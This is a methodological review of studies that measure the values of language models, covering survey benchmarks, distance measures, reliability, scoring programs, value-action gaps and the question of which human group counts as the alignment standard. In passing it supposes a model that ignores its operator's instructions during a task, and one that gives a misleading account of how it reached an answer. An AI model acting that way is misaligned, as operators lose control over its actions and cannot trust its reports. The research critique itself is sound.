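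Each model answered the questions in 625 invented situations, which covered every combination of five levels of pressure on four factors (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy). The paper gives two figures for the number of queries. The abstract gives 150,000 per model, which fits 242 × 625 = 151,250. The methods section gives a total of about 31.8 million, or 300,000 for each of the 106 models. The figures would agree if each model went through the whole set twice, perhaps once answering directly and once reasoning first. Either number is ample, and the discrepancy does not affect the main results.

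A model that answers many times produces a spread of scores, as does a country full of people. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions with a measure called the 2-Wasserstein distance. It reflects how much it would take to reshape one distribution into the other. They treat each distribution as bell-shaped, which allows them to separate the squared distance into two parts: one for the difference between the averages and one for the difference in spread. For a single value, the formula is

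W² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations. Suppose a model averages 0.8 on self-direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a country averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The squared distance is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, so the distance is about 0.32, and nine-tenths of the squared distance comes from the averages. The version for ten values works in the same way but also takes account of how the values vary together.

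The two countries farthest apart have a distance of 0.484, and most of the models are farther than that from even their closest country. About 92 per cent of the squared gap comes from differences between averages, so the models differ from people mainly in their average answers and only slightly in how widely their answers spread.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from this distance between models and people that models make poor substitutes for people in social-science experiments. That conclusion needs little further support, because a substitute for survey respondents should resemble them. But nobody has shown that a tutor or a legal assistant should have the value profile of an average survey respondent, so treating the same distance as a fault in those jobs requires a further argument.

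The size of the gap also depends on the choice of baseline. National averages tend to be close together because each combines many people who disagree, while individuals are much more scattered. Zhang and colleagues also report a simpler measure, the straight-line distance from the average respondent, which averages 0.527 for humans. Of the 22 models in their main table, two are closer than that, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 is about the same at 0.536. Most are farther away, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the farthest at 1.505. So although most of the models are unlike any country, a few are no more unusual than an ordinary person.

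The comparison of spreads is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues write that models' answers vary less than those of any national group, but by their own figures this is true of only 11 of the 21 models. A country's spread also comes from different people, while a model's comes from one system answering repeatedly. One person who filled in the survey hundreds of times would probably vary less than a nation too, so a small spread alone doesn't justify calling the models' values "crystallized", as Zhang and colleagues do.

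Some of their terms present the human average as a standard to meet. Their table labels it "Global Consensus", although few people may hold the average position. They also find that instruction-tuned models score roughly closer to that average after step-by-step reasoning than when they answer directly, and they call this a shift towards "human norms". But the average only records what people said they cared about in a survey, so departing from it doesn't break a rule.

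### From repeated answers to an "intrinsic value system"

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models "do possess an intrinsic value system". This is a strong attribution claim, because they define a model's values as a latent, stable structure of preferences that shows in its judgements across diverse contexts.

Zhang and colleagues begin their argument with a test that has little to do with values. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had to predict the emoji that goes with a tweet, answering each item five times. On more than half of the items, the answers varied between runs. Even so, consistency, or how often a model repeated its most common answer, exceeded accuracy by 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.39 for GPT-4o. On mathematics questions, the two measures were close. Zhang and colleagues infer that the answers cluster around a "stable internal attractor", and they call this stable orientation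 the model's value.

The emoji test shows that some of the model's errors are systematic, but not that they reflect its values. That would require evidence that the errors follow from what the model prioritises. For example, researchers could test whether it chooses emojis that express excitement over emojis that express caution, and whether it makes similar choices in other tasks.

The survey results are better evidence, because different models give recognisably different profiles when asked the same questions. But Zhang and colleagues also tested ways of shifting each of the ten values in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. They counted a shift as effective only if it passed a threshold based on typical differences between countries on a single value. Under their method, changing the prompt was sufficient for 12 of the 20 combinations of model and value. If a prompt can move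 a profile by about as much as one country differs from another, the profile does not fit easily with the word "intrinsic", or with their earlier statement that the underlying preferences are largely impervious to changes made while the model is in use.

The researchers answer this by describing a model's values as a distribution, with a centre that comes from training and variation around it that comes from the prompt. They reject the idea that a model has a fixed personality like a person's. On that account, a large shift under pressure is compatible with a stable centre, just as an honest person might lie at gunpoint. The account is reasonable, and easier to test than a bare claim that models have values. It is also more modest than the abstract's claim to "empirically confirm" an intrinsic value system. The researchers acknowledge that their questionnaires were designed for people and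 may miss features peculiar to models, and that most of their prompts were in English.

### "Idealized" values and "aligned" targets

The next step relies more on adjectives. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that the models gather around an "idealized value core", and in the introduction they describe these values as positive. Elsewhere they place the models at the "socially endorsed extreme" of human values. These phrases suggest that models express what people would admire.

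The profile itself is less flattering. Zhang and colleagues sorted the human respondents into five clusters, and most of the leading closed models came closest to one that contains about 10 per cent of the respondents. They named this cluster the "Dynamic Challenger", and its highest scores are for stimulation (0.85), power (0.69) and self-direction (0.65). They named another cluster, which has low scores on everything, the "Quiet Conformist". Their glossary defines power as social status, dominance, and control over people and resources, which many people would hesitate to call an ideal. The models' own top three values are most often some combination of stimulation, self-direction, hedonism and achievement.

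Researchers could test whether people see this profile as an ideal by asking respondents how an admirable person would answer the survey, or how they would want an assistant to answer it, and comparing those answers with the models'. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that training on human approval probably pushed the models towards socially endorsed answers. That may be true, but a hypothesis about where the profile came from can't be the evidence that people see it as an ideal. Even if people did admire the profile, concluding that models ought to have it would require a further premise.

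The paper's last step is a method for changing a model's values, called an "Alignment Prescription". For each value, the method recommends the least resource-intensive intervention that should produce a big enough shift. From least to most intensive, the options are a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, additional training on examples or preferences, and a return to the first stage of training. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the method with four targets: raising power to 0.85, raising tradition to 0.85, lowering stimulation to 0.15 and lowering universalism to 0.15.

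The last target shows what "alignment" means here. The glossary defines universalism as understanding, tolerance and protection of all people and nature. A developer who wanted a less tolerant model could use the method to get one, and the result would be a success by the paper's measure. "Aligned" therefore means "moved to a chosen target", which is a good engineering notion. But the researchers describe the process in medical terms, with diagnoses, deviations and prescriptions, and write about correcting values. A doctor can justify a prescription with an account of health, but the paper has no corresponding account of which values a model should have. It can therefore describe how far a value is from its target, but not whether anything was wrong with that value.

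Even as engineering, the method is only partly successful. On a second dataset, the intervention it recommended was the effective one that required the fewest resources in 14 of 20 cases, or 70 per cent. All 12 recommendations to use a prompt were right, but only 2 of the other 8 were. A prompt was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so always recommending one would have been right 85 per cent of the time.

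In their discussion section, Zhang and colleagues go further and infer from the narrow spread of the survey answers that models are "highly disciplined tools engineered to serve human purposes" and not frightening autonomous entities. But a model could answer questions about tradition and security very consistently and still ignore its operator's instructions during a task. A conclusion about control requires evidence of how models behave when someone tries to control them.

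They use the word "alignment" more carefully in an earlier passage about training, where a reader can see which sense each finding concerns. They distinguish how far training moves a model's values, how tightly it concentrates them and how close it brings them to people's values, and they warn that strong alignment "does not intrinsically equate to human alignment". They show that instruction tuning moved some early Llama models in a direction well away from the human average, while it moved Qwen models almost straight towards it.

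### Names that match the measurement

Moore, Deshpande and Yang avoid this ambiguity in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, which examines something close to what *VAL-Bench* measures. They asked models roughly eight thousand questions on more than 300 topics and compared the answers across paraphrases, related questions, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations into four languages. They call the result "value consistency" and define it as the similarity of those answers. A high score therefore shows that the answers were similar, but gives readers no reason to think they were good.

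A study of ordinary conversations can be descriptive in the same way. *Values in the Wild* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, analysed more than 300,000 conversations between people and AI systems. According to Gupta and colleagues, it catalogued about 3,000 values and found that models often emphasise helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. This finding describes what the models emphasise in conversation and is not praise, although all three values sound like virtues. A model can stress transparency and still give a misleading account of how it reached an answer, and whether helpfulness is good depends on what the user is trying to do.

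Researchers who want to score alignment can state the standard they are measuring against. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2026) starts with a constitution (a written description of a value system) and a set of scenarios. Models judge one another's responses, and the method combines their judgements into a score for each model's alignment "to the given constitution". The score still depends on how well models can judge this alignment. But because the constitution is stated, a reader who rejects it can treat a high score as a description of the model rather than a recommendation. The paper's subtitle, *A Comparative Behavioral Measure of Value Alignment*, doesn't mention the constitution, so writers who cite the work should say that the scores are relative to one.

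## What must be shown before a paper says which values a model expresses?

Even a claim that a model expresses a value needs evidence. The researcher has to define the value and use an instrument that measures it. The result has to recur when she repeats the question, rewords it or changes the order of the options. If a person or program identifies the values in the model's text, the researcher has to show that other scorers would identify the same ones. She also has to state which models, tasks and situations the result covers.

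Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested several of these requirements together in *STONIC*. They gave 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations, each a model with fixed settings and a fixed prompt format. They checked whether questionnaire ratings, choices between options and values found in free text agreed, keeping separate what researchers often merge into one profile. They used only models that anyone can download, most of them small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

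### A defined concept and a valid instrument

An instrument has construct validity to the degree that it measures the concept its users say it measures. Chetvergov and colleagues follow a recommendation they credit to Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), that researchers name the construct, its proxy, how they turn the proxy into numbers, and the scope. If, in a hypothetical case, a model rates respect for tradition 2 out of 6, the construct is tradition in Schwartz's sense, the proxy is the model's answer to a question about tradition, the number comes from a six-point scale, and the scope is one model and one wording. The proxy can fail even when researchers name all four correctly. If the model gives low ratings to every statement about itself, its rating of 2 reflects how it uses the scale and is little evidence of how much it values tradition.

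*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt that questionnaires written for people are valid for language models. The popular questionnaires are probably in the models' training data, so models may reproduce familiar answers. Many items, such as "I am talkative", are also abstract, and it is unclear how they apply to a language model.

Han and colleagues, who tried to build a better instrument, were also dissatisfied with datasets in which annotators or language models label each text with the value it seems to express. Such a label records what a reader sees in the text, which may reflect a stereotype of people who hold that value. The researchers took 20 items from each of two such datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA, and asked 40 people per item whether they would say or do the same. They then compared the answers with the same people's scores on a Schwartz questionnaire.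 The original label matched the questionnaire results for only one ValueNet item and two FULCRA items. The true rates are uncertain, because the samples are small and only about half of the items correlated clearly with any value, but the results still give good reason not to rely on such labels without checking them.

For their own instrument, they collected 104 real requests for help or advice from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the newspaper column *Dear Abby*. GPT-4o wrote five contrasting replies to each, for a total of 520 items. An average of 46 people per item rated how similar the reply was to their own thoughts, and they also filled in a Schwartz questionnaire. An item counts towards a value if people's ratings of it correlate with their scores on that value at 0.3 or more. When a model later rates the same replies, a high score for security means that it endorses replies that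 security-minded people endorse. This definition is clear and doesn't depend on anyone's impression of what a reply expresses.

Some of the resulting items look odd. One reply to a person who asked what to do about feeling lonely suggested getting back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues. People's ratings of this reply correlated at +0.49 with achievement and −0.34 with benevolence. Ambitious people may read it as advice about networking, but the correlations could also be partly chance. With 520 items and ten values, there are 5,200 correlations to test. If no reply were related to any value, about 260 of them would still pass the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Han and colleagues found 549 that passed their criteria, so many of the relationships are probably real, but a sizeable share may not be.

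In support of the items, they note that when a reply correlates with several values in the same direction, those values tend to be neighbours on Schwartz's circle. Chance correlations would show this pattern too, because people who score high on one value tend to score high on its neighbours. A stronger test would be whether the selected items correlate with the same values in a new sample of people.

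### What the reliability figures establish

Han and colleagues measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how far the items for one value rise and fall together:

α = N/(N − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here N is the number of items. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If the items are strongly correlated, the total varies much more, and alpha approaches 1. Alpha for *Value Portrait* ranges from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.70.

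Because Han and colleagues calculated alpha across many models, these figures show that models that endorse one power item tend to endorse the others. They don't show that a particular model would give the same rating if asked again or asked in different words. They also don't show that the items measure power, since the ratings could move together for another reason, such as a model's general tendency to rate high or low. Models differ in this tendency. In the benchmark's personality results, Alibaba's Qwen-Max averages about 4 out of 6 on every trait, while the September 2024 version of Mistral Small averages about 2. Han and colleagues subtract each model's average rating before comparing its values, which keeps this tendency out of the value profiles, but it would still inflate an alpha calculated from unadjusted ratings.

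One of their experiments raises a question about validity that can't be settled by calculating alpha. When they prompted GPT-4o to value benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. But the result might instead mean that the benevolence items measure benevolence poorly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

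### Repeating, rewording and reordering the question

A researcher who wants to describe what users will see has to sample a model's answers repeatedly at realistic settings. Researchers often set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. Chetvergov and colleagues did so and took one answer per question. This makes an experiment easier to reproduce, but the model then nearly always gives its most probable answer. If it assigns 51 per cent probability to one option and 49 per cent to the other, it will give the first nearly every time and appear to have a firm preference. At the higher temperatures that many products use, its answers would split almost evenly.

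Wording affects scores more on some tasks than on others. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had language models write five versions of each prompt. Scores varied by 9.3 per cent of their average on a Schwartz questionnaire, but by only 2.5 per cent when models chose between courses of action in everyday situations. The rewrites were mild, since the instruction was only to make the prompt clearer, and they didn't include a change of language or a user who argues back.

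Huang and colleagues average results across their versions of the prompt, and Han and colleagues average across six (three wordings, each with the options in two orders). An average depends less on the details of any one prompt, but it also hides how much the results varied between prompts, so a paper should report the spread as well.

The order of the options can also change the answer. Chetvergov and colleagues presented every pair of options twice, swapping the positions, so a model that ignored position would choose option A exactly half the time. Of the 18 configurations with enough valid data, ten favoured option A and eight favoured option B, and A's share of choices ranged from 39 to 66 per cent. To reach 66 per cent, a model has to choose A in both orders for at least about 31 per cent of the pairs. For those pairs, a researcher who used only one order would have recorded a preference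 for the option's content when the model was choosing by position.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

The situations in *STONIC* come from four collections: the 104 requests in *Value Portrait*, 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems, 1,360 everyday dilemmas and 680 short moral choices. Each situation comes with ready-made responses. The model first rates each response separately, using one of six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". It then chooses between the responses in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. In a separate task, it writes its own answer without seeing any responses. Later it chooses between that answer and each ready-made response.

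One *Value Portrait* situation shows why Chetvergov and colleagues keep these tasks separate, since an average of the three results would not describe any of them. GLM-4.7-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rated five responses one at a time and gave the highest rating to advice about personal growth and building a support network. When it chose between pairs of responses, it picked a different response in all eight comparisons that included it. When it wrote its own answer, the answer was about consulting a divorce attorney, making a plan and regaining control.

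The main behavioural test measures whether a model chooses the responses it rated higher. A choice scores 1 if the model picks the higher-rated response, 0 if it picks the lower-rated one and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. The effect is the average score minus 0.5, so chance performance gives zero. Chetvergov and colleagues calculate this effect for each collection and then average the four results, which keeps the 3,000 AI dilemmas from outweighing the 104 requests.

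The researchers set their criteria before looking at the results. To count as supported, an effect needs at least 80 per cent valid data and 80 usable situations in every collection. It must also remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, point the same way in at least three collections, and keep its direction when any one collection is left out.

| Question | Configurations with an estimate | Met every criterion | Median result |
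|---|---|---|---|
| Do ratings predict choices? | 17 | 10 | 0.228 above chance |
| Do ratings and choices give the same profile? | 17 | 0 | Correlation of 0.73 |
| Do ratings and free answers give the same profile? | 18 | 0 | Correlation of 0.43 |
| Do choices and free answers give the same profile? | 23 | 0 | Correlation of 0.50 |
| Does the model prefer its own earlier answer? | 24 | 17 | 0.790 on a scale from −1 to 1 |

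For the ten configurations that met every criterion, the median effect of 0.228 means that the model picked the higher-rated response about 73 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The other seven fell short only because they had too little valid data. Their effects were positive in every collection and remained significant after the correction. This is fairly good evidence that ratings and choices are related in these models, although a model that goes against its own ratings in about a quarter of cases is far from perfectly consistent.

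The profile comparisons are harder to interpret. Chetvergov and colleagues used a program to assign Schwartz values to each response and then ranked the ten values separately for each task. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings from two tasks are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated. The median of 0.73 for ratings and choices is fairly high, but individual configurations ranged from −0.38 to 0.95. Ratings and choices are also more likely to agree with each other than with free answers, because both use the same ready-made responses with the same labels, while each free answer is a new text that the program has to score.

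Similar rankings are not enough to show that two tasks reveal the same profile, because a model that mentions safety in nearly every answer will have similar profiles whatever the situation. A stricter test is whether a model's ratings and free answer for the same situation resemble each other more than ratings for one situation and a free answer for another, paired at random from the same collection. They did for all 18 configurations with an estimate, but the median advantage was only 0.070 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1.

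No configuration met the criteria for a shared profile for any pair of tasks, because the program identified values in too few texts. The criteria required it to identify values in 80 per cent of the texts in every collection, but it found none in nearly half of the free answers. This result doesn't show that the profiles differ, but nobody has yet established that they are the same, so merging them in a paper means assuming that they are.

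Conformity's rank shows how much the choice of task can matter. It ranked ninth of the ten values on a Schwartz questionnaire, but first in the ratings and second in the choices. Some of this difference may come from which models were included, since fewer configurations gave usable answers to the questionnaire. Still, a paper that used only the questionnaire would have reported that conformity is a low priority for models.

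### Why missing answers are not zeros

Many configurations failed to answer in the required format, especially base models, which have learned only to continue text. Scoring missing answers as neutral can make a model look less consistent just because it formatted its answers badly. Suppose a model gives usable choices for 60 of 100 pairs and picks the higher-rated response in 45 of them, which is 75 per cent, or 0.25 above chance. If the researcher gives the 40 missing pairs the neutral score of 0.5, the average falls to 65 per cent and the effect to 0.15. For a model with no usable answers, the effect would be exactly zero, which readers would take as evidence that its ratings and choices are unrelated.

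Ignoring missing answers can also mislead, because a model may fail to answer in the very situations where it would have been inconsistent, so the criteria set a minimum for coverage. Below that minimum, Chetvergov and colleagues report the estimate but don't count the effect as supported.

They treat a conflict between the two orders differently. In the test of a model's own answers, a comparison scores 1 if the model picks its own answer in both orders, −1 if it picks the ready-made response in both, and 0 if its choice changes with the order. The average includes these zeros because the model did answer, and its answers showed no stable preference.

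All 17 configurations that met the criteria for this test preferred their own answers, with scores from 0.508 to 0.932. Chetvergov and colleagues call this the strongest result that holds across tasks. But it is weak evidence about values, because a model could prefer its own answer for being longer, more detailed or in a familiar style. Chetvergov and colleagues also found that models often preferred their own answers even when the value profile of those answers differed from that of the models' ratings.

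### Agreement between scorers

A researcher can record a model's choice directly when it picks an option, but someone has to decide which values a written paragraph expresses. Chetvergov and colleagues ran the same free answers through five scoring programs. Some look for any mention of a value, while others also judge whether the text supports or opposes it. On average, their main program ranked universalism in the bottom two of the ten values, while another ranked it first. For individual answers, four of the programs picked the same leading value as the fifth, which served as the reference, between 31 and 82 per cent of the time.

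Some disagreement between programs that detect values is legitimate. An answer that warns against ambition mentions achievement but doesn't support it, so a program that detects mentions and one that detects support should give different results. A paper has to say which of these it means by "expresses", because readers may otherwise mistake a warning for an endorsement.

Human judgement doesn't fully settle which values an answer expresses. Chetvergov and colleagues obtained three human annotations for each of 200 answers. The annotators agreed moderately on which values were present, scoring 0.415 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. A scorer based on FULCRA came closest to the majority judgement, but that comparison covered only 91 of the answers.

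The same FULCRA labels did badly in the check by Han and colleagues, but the two results don't contradict each other. The annotators said which values they saw in a text, while the participants in *Value Portrait* said whether they agreed with it, and Han and colleagues then looked at what those participants valued. Chetvergov and colleagues found that the two approaches gave almost unrelated results for the same responses. "This reply expresses security" can therefore mean that readers see security in it or that people who value security endorse it, and evidence for one meaning doesn't support the other.

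Averages can make scoring programs appear to agree more than they do. When Chetvergov and colleagues ranked 17 configurations by overall consistency, all five scoring programs gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations from 0.97 to 0.99. But part of the overall score is how often ratings match choices, and that part is the same whichever program scores the text. The similar rankings therefore don't show that the programs label the answers correctly.

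### A stated scope

The situations a researcher selects also influence the profile. In *STONIC*, the leading value in free answers was security for the AI dilemmas and the short moral choices, conformity for the everyday dilemmas, and benevolence for the requests from *Value Portrait*. A researcher who used only the AI dilemmas could have reported that models put security first, although this would not have held for the everyday dilemmas or the *Value Portrait* requests.

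The scope should also include the model's version, because a claim that is true of one version may be false of another. On *Value Portrait*, the September 2024 version of Mistral Small scored −0.22 for benevolence, below its own average across all items. The January 2025 version scored 0.92, one of the highest scores in the study.

A complete expression claim might read, "In free answers to 1,360 everyday dilemmas, at temperature zero, this version of the model expressed conformity most strongly, according to this scoring program." This is clumsy for an abstract, so an author can reasonably move some of the details to the next sentence. But leaving them out turns a claim about a particular test into a claim about the model in general.

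### Stated values and chosen actions

People sometimes endorse a value and then act against it, which psychologists call the value–action gap. To look for this gap in models, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, combined 12 countries, 11 social topics and 56 values from Schwartz's theory into 7,392 cases. In each case, the model first rated its agreement with the value. In a separate task, it chose between two written actions, one reflecting the value and one going against it.

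They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Claude Sonnet 4. The rate of conflict between the stated value and the chosen action was lowest for GPT-4o, at 14.3 per cent of cases, and highest for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 19.2 per cent.

Shen and colleagues nevertheless describe some of the alignment rates as strikingly low, because they use a different measure, the F1 score. In their study, this score depends only on cases in which the model rejected the value in at least one of the tasks. Suppose a model accepts 80 of 100 values in both tasks, rejects 5 in both and gives conflicting answers on 15. Its answers match 85 per cent of the time, but its F1 score is (2 × 5)/(2 × 5 + 15), or 0.40. The score helps show whether a model's rejections carry over to its actions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 0.179 suggests that its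 rejections mostly did not. But readers could easily mistake 0.179 for the share of cases in which stated values and actions agreed. Shen and colleagues warn that F1 scores tend to be low when one answer is much more common than the other.

The actions may account for part of the gap. A language model wrote them, and when people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90, they judged 88 per cent to be correct. If about one action in eight doesn't represent its value well, a model can appear inconsistent when it isn't. In one case, a model rejected the value "social power" at work but chose an action that involved delegating tasks and holding a team to its deadlines, which many managers do without any desire to dominate people.

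Huang and colleagues compared models with people. They turned 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each offering four actions that represented different values. Ten models answered these questions and a Schwartz questionnaire: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM-4.5. Fifty-five people in the United States answered the questionnaire and a sample of the multiple-choice questions, but Huang and colleagues analysed only the answers of the 47 who passed enough attention checks.

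The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Since each correlation compares only ten values, the difference means little. Both correlations are too low for a questionnaire to predict the choices well.

This may reflect differences in the quality of the options rather than a failure by the models, or the people, to act on their values. Language models wrote the options here as well, and the options written for some values may have been better advice than others. If the security option is to see a lawyer and the power option is to threaten the other side, most respondents will choose the lawyer, whatever they said about security on the questionnaire. This would also help explain why the ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair.

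The newest models in both studies came out in mid-2025, so neither covers the leading models of late 2026. *STONIC* includes some newer models, such as Qwen3.6, but none of the large proprietary ones. In both studies, an "action" is a choice between written descriptions, so neither tested what a model does when it can send an email or spend money.

### What an attribution claim would need

An attribution claim concerns a stable property of the model, which a careful measurement alone cannot establish. The researcher would need to show that a value profile from one task predicts what the model does in quite different tasks, including some with real consequences, such as deciding whether to share a customer's data. She would also have to rule out simpler explanations for the profile, including the position of the options, how the model uses the scale, and the quality of the advice offered.

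Some evidence supports attributing values to models. Ratings predicted choices better than chance in all 17 configurations with an estimate, across four quite different collections of situations, which is hard to explain if the answers are arbitrary. People are inconsistent too. When Huang and colleagues repeated some scenarios within one session with the options reordered, people gave the same answer only 69.4 per cent of the time. Their questionnaire answers also predicted their choices poorly, but nobody concludes from these results that they have no values.

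The comparison with people is limited because we attribute values to them on much broader evidence than a questionnaire. If a woman has kept the Sabbath for thirty years and turned down jobs that required Saturday work, a careless answer about tradition wouldn't convince us that she doesn't value it. Researchers have no comparable record for most models. A model can also express a value on request. When Huang and colleagues told four of the models to pick the action that best fitted a named value, the models succeeded 88.7 per cent of the time on average. Since models can usually identify the action that fits a value, a researcher who sees a model express one has to show that neither the prompt nor the situation called for it.

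Evidence from inside a model could help. Chetvergov and colleagues recorded their models' internal states and trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict the answers from them. For instruction-tuned models, probes using the state just before the first word of output predicted ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.81, and paired choices with 72.5 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. But these probes predict which rating or option the model will give and do not identify a value behind it. The correlation was only 0.25 when probes predicted the Schwartz values in free answers. A probe trained on choices in one collection and applied to another did worse than a baseline with shuffled labels.

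A probe can successfully predict a model's answer from an internal state even if that state doesn't cause the answer. In the same way, the number of umbrellas in the street can predict rain, but taking the umbrellas away wouldn't stop the rain. To test for a cause, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the expressed values change with it.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) looks for the internal mechanisms behind the values that models express with and without a prompt that asks for them. This distinction matters when attributing a value to a model. Suppose researchers found components that supported security in a model's ratings, choices and free answers when the prompt did not mention security, and that disabling them weakened security in all three. This would be strong evidence for a stable property of the model. If the components mattered only when the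 prompt asked for security, the result would show only that the model can play a security-minded character.

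## Does a model that answers as people do count as aligned?

Many papers compare a model's answers with people's and report a close match as alignment. The result depends on which people the researcher picks and which features of their answers she compares.

### One profile, two groups

Suppose a model's average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, are 2.0 for tradition and 5.0 for self-direction, which is the value of thinking and choosing independently. People in group A average 2.5 and 4.8, and people in group B average 4.8 and 3.0. The straight-line distance between two profiles is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

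Distance from A = √((2.0 − 2.5)² + (5.0 − 4.8)²) = √0.29 ≈ 0.54

Distance from B = √((2.0 − 4.8)² + (5.0 − 3.0)²) = √11.84 ≈ 3.44

Two papers could measure the same answers correctly and still disagree, with one calling the model aligned because it used group A for comparison and the other calling it misaligned because it used group B. The distance between the model's answers and each group's answers doesn't show which group should be the standard.

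More training can't remove the conflict. Groups A and B are 2.92 apart, so any model must be at least 1.46 from one of them. A model with ratings of 3.65 and 3.9 would be 1.46 from both, and people in either group might find its advice odd. Pooling the two groups into "people in general" still involves a choice, because the pooled average depends on how many people the researcher includes from each.

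In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) treat alignment as a quantity that depends on whose answers the researcher uses. They compared nine models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls in the United States with those of the public and of 60 demographic groups. They point out that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and that matching a group's racist views would be undesirable.

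Their models are long out of date, but one of their findings has held up in later work, that OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well off. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten newer commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. They found a similar social gradient, with the models' answers closer on average to those of people with more education, higher incomes and less religious commitment.

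Country mattered more than any single social characteristic. The similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.09 higher for Swedes than for Bulgarians, equivalent to about one point on a question with a 0-to-10 scale. The largest gap within a social characteristic was 0.05, between Protestants and both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), who put moral and civic questions to a model in several languages, also found the closest match with Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

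### What an average hides

If half the people in a population answer 1 to a five-point question and half answer 5, a model that always answers 3 matches the population's average, although nobody gave that answer.

Santurkar and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole distributions of answers. They used a simpler form of the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that answers would have to move for the two distributions to match. They convert it to a score for each question and average the scores:

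Score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here W is the distance and N is the number of options. In the example, each of the model's answers would have to move two points, so W is 2 and the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A model that answered 1 half the time and 5 half the time would score 1.

The researchers found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 lacked the spread of opinion that people have. It typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option, even where people disagreed. Its answers came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. A researcher who looked only at each group's most common answer would have called the model highly representative of Democrats, although it reproduced little of the variety in their views.

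Wightman and colleagues instead put each question to a model 20 times, keep its most frequent answer, and compare that answer with each respondent's. The score for a question falls in proportion to the gap between the two answers, and they average the scores over questions and people. Because they keep only one answer per question, a model does not score higher for reproducing the variety in people's answers.

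If a model always gives the same answer, the average gap between its answer and people's answers is smallest when it gives the population's median. In the divided population, the gap averages two points whether the model always answers 1, 3 or 5. If even a few people answer 3, 3 becomes the best answer. A model can therefore score well by giving middling answers, without sharing many people's outlook.

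A tendency to choose the middle of the scale probably affects the ranking of models. Scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, and the three highest went to Claude Opus 4.7, Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6. Wightman and colleagues report that all three tend to choose the middle of the scale (the finding for Opus 4.6 is in their appendix).

They tested whether middling answers could also explain the differences between groups by inventing a model that always chose the midpoint. Its pattern of scores did not account for the main differences, though it may explain part of the result for some groups. When they resampled the models' answers, the overall scores moved noticeably, but the differences between groups stayed stable. They conclude that a specific score "does not carry much meaning". Their data therefore support the claim that these models answer more like Swedes than like Bulgarians, but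 not the claim that Opus 4.7 is the best aligned of the ten.

The choice of questions also matters. For most of the models, a respondent's country explained much less of the variation in scores on the 21 questions based on Schwartz's theory than on the full set of 47, which also covered subjects such as climate change, trust and the European Union. Two people with the same abstract values can disagree about those subjects, so a model may resemble one of them on the short questionnaire and the other on the long one.

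### How values fit together

A model can match a population's full distribution of answers on every question without combining those answers as people do. Suppose half of a population rates tradition 5 and self-direction 1, while the other half does the reverse. A model rates both values 5 in half of its runs and both 1 in the rest. It matches the population perfectly on each question and would get a perfect score on a measure that averages over questions, even though none of its runs produces a pair of ratings that anyone in the population gave.

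In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of structure by adapting Q methodology, a technique from psychology in which people sort statements into columns with a fixed number of places. Only 8 of the 140 moral statements could go in the top column and 8 in the bottom, with the rest in seven columns between. These limits forced a choice between statements that could all have been rated "very important" if there were no limit on each rating.

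Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted the statements into columns. Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, and a program placed each ranking into the same columns. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two temperature settings, which gave 240 rankings.

The researchers found three shared viewpoints among the people and named them "Empathic Protection", "Civic Decency" and "Liberty & Accountability". They then mapped the statements, using each statement's positions in the three viewpoints as its coordinates, so statements with similar positions across the viewpoints lie close together. They made a similar map for each model from how its rankings varied across the ten runs.

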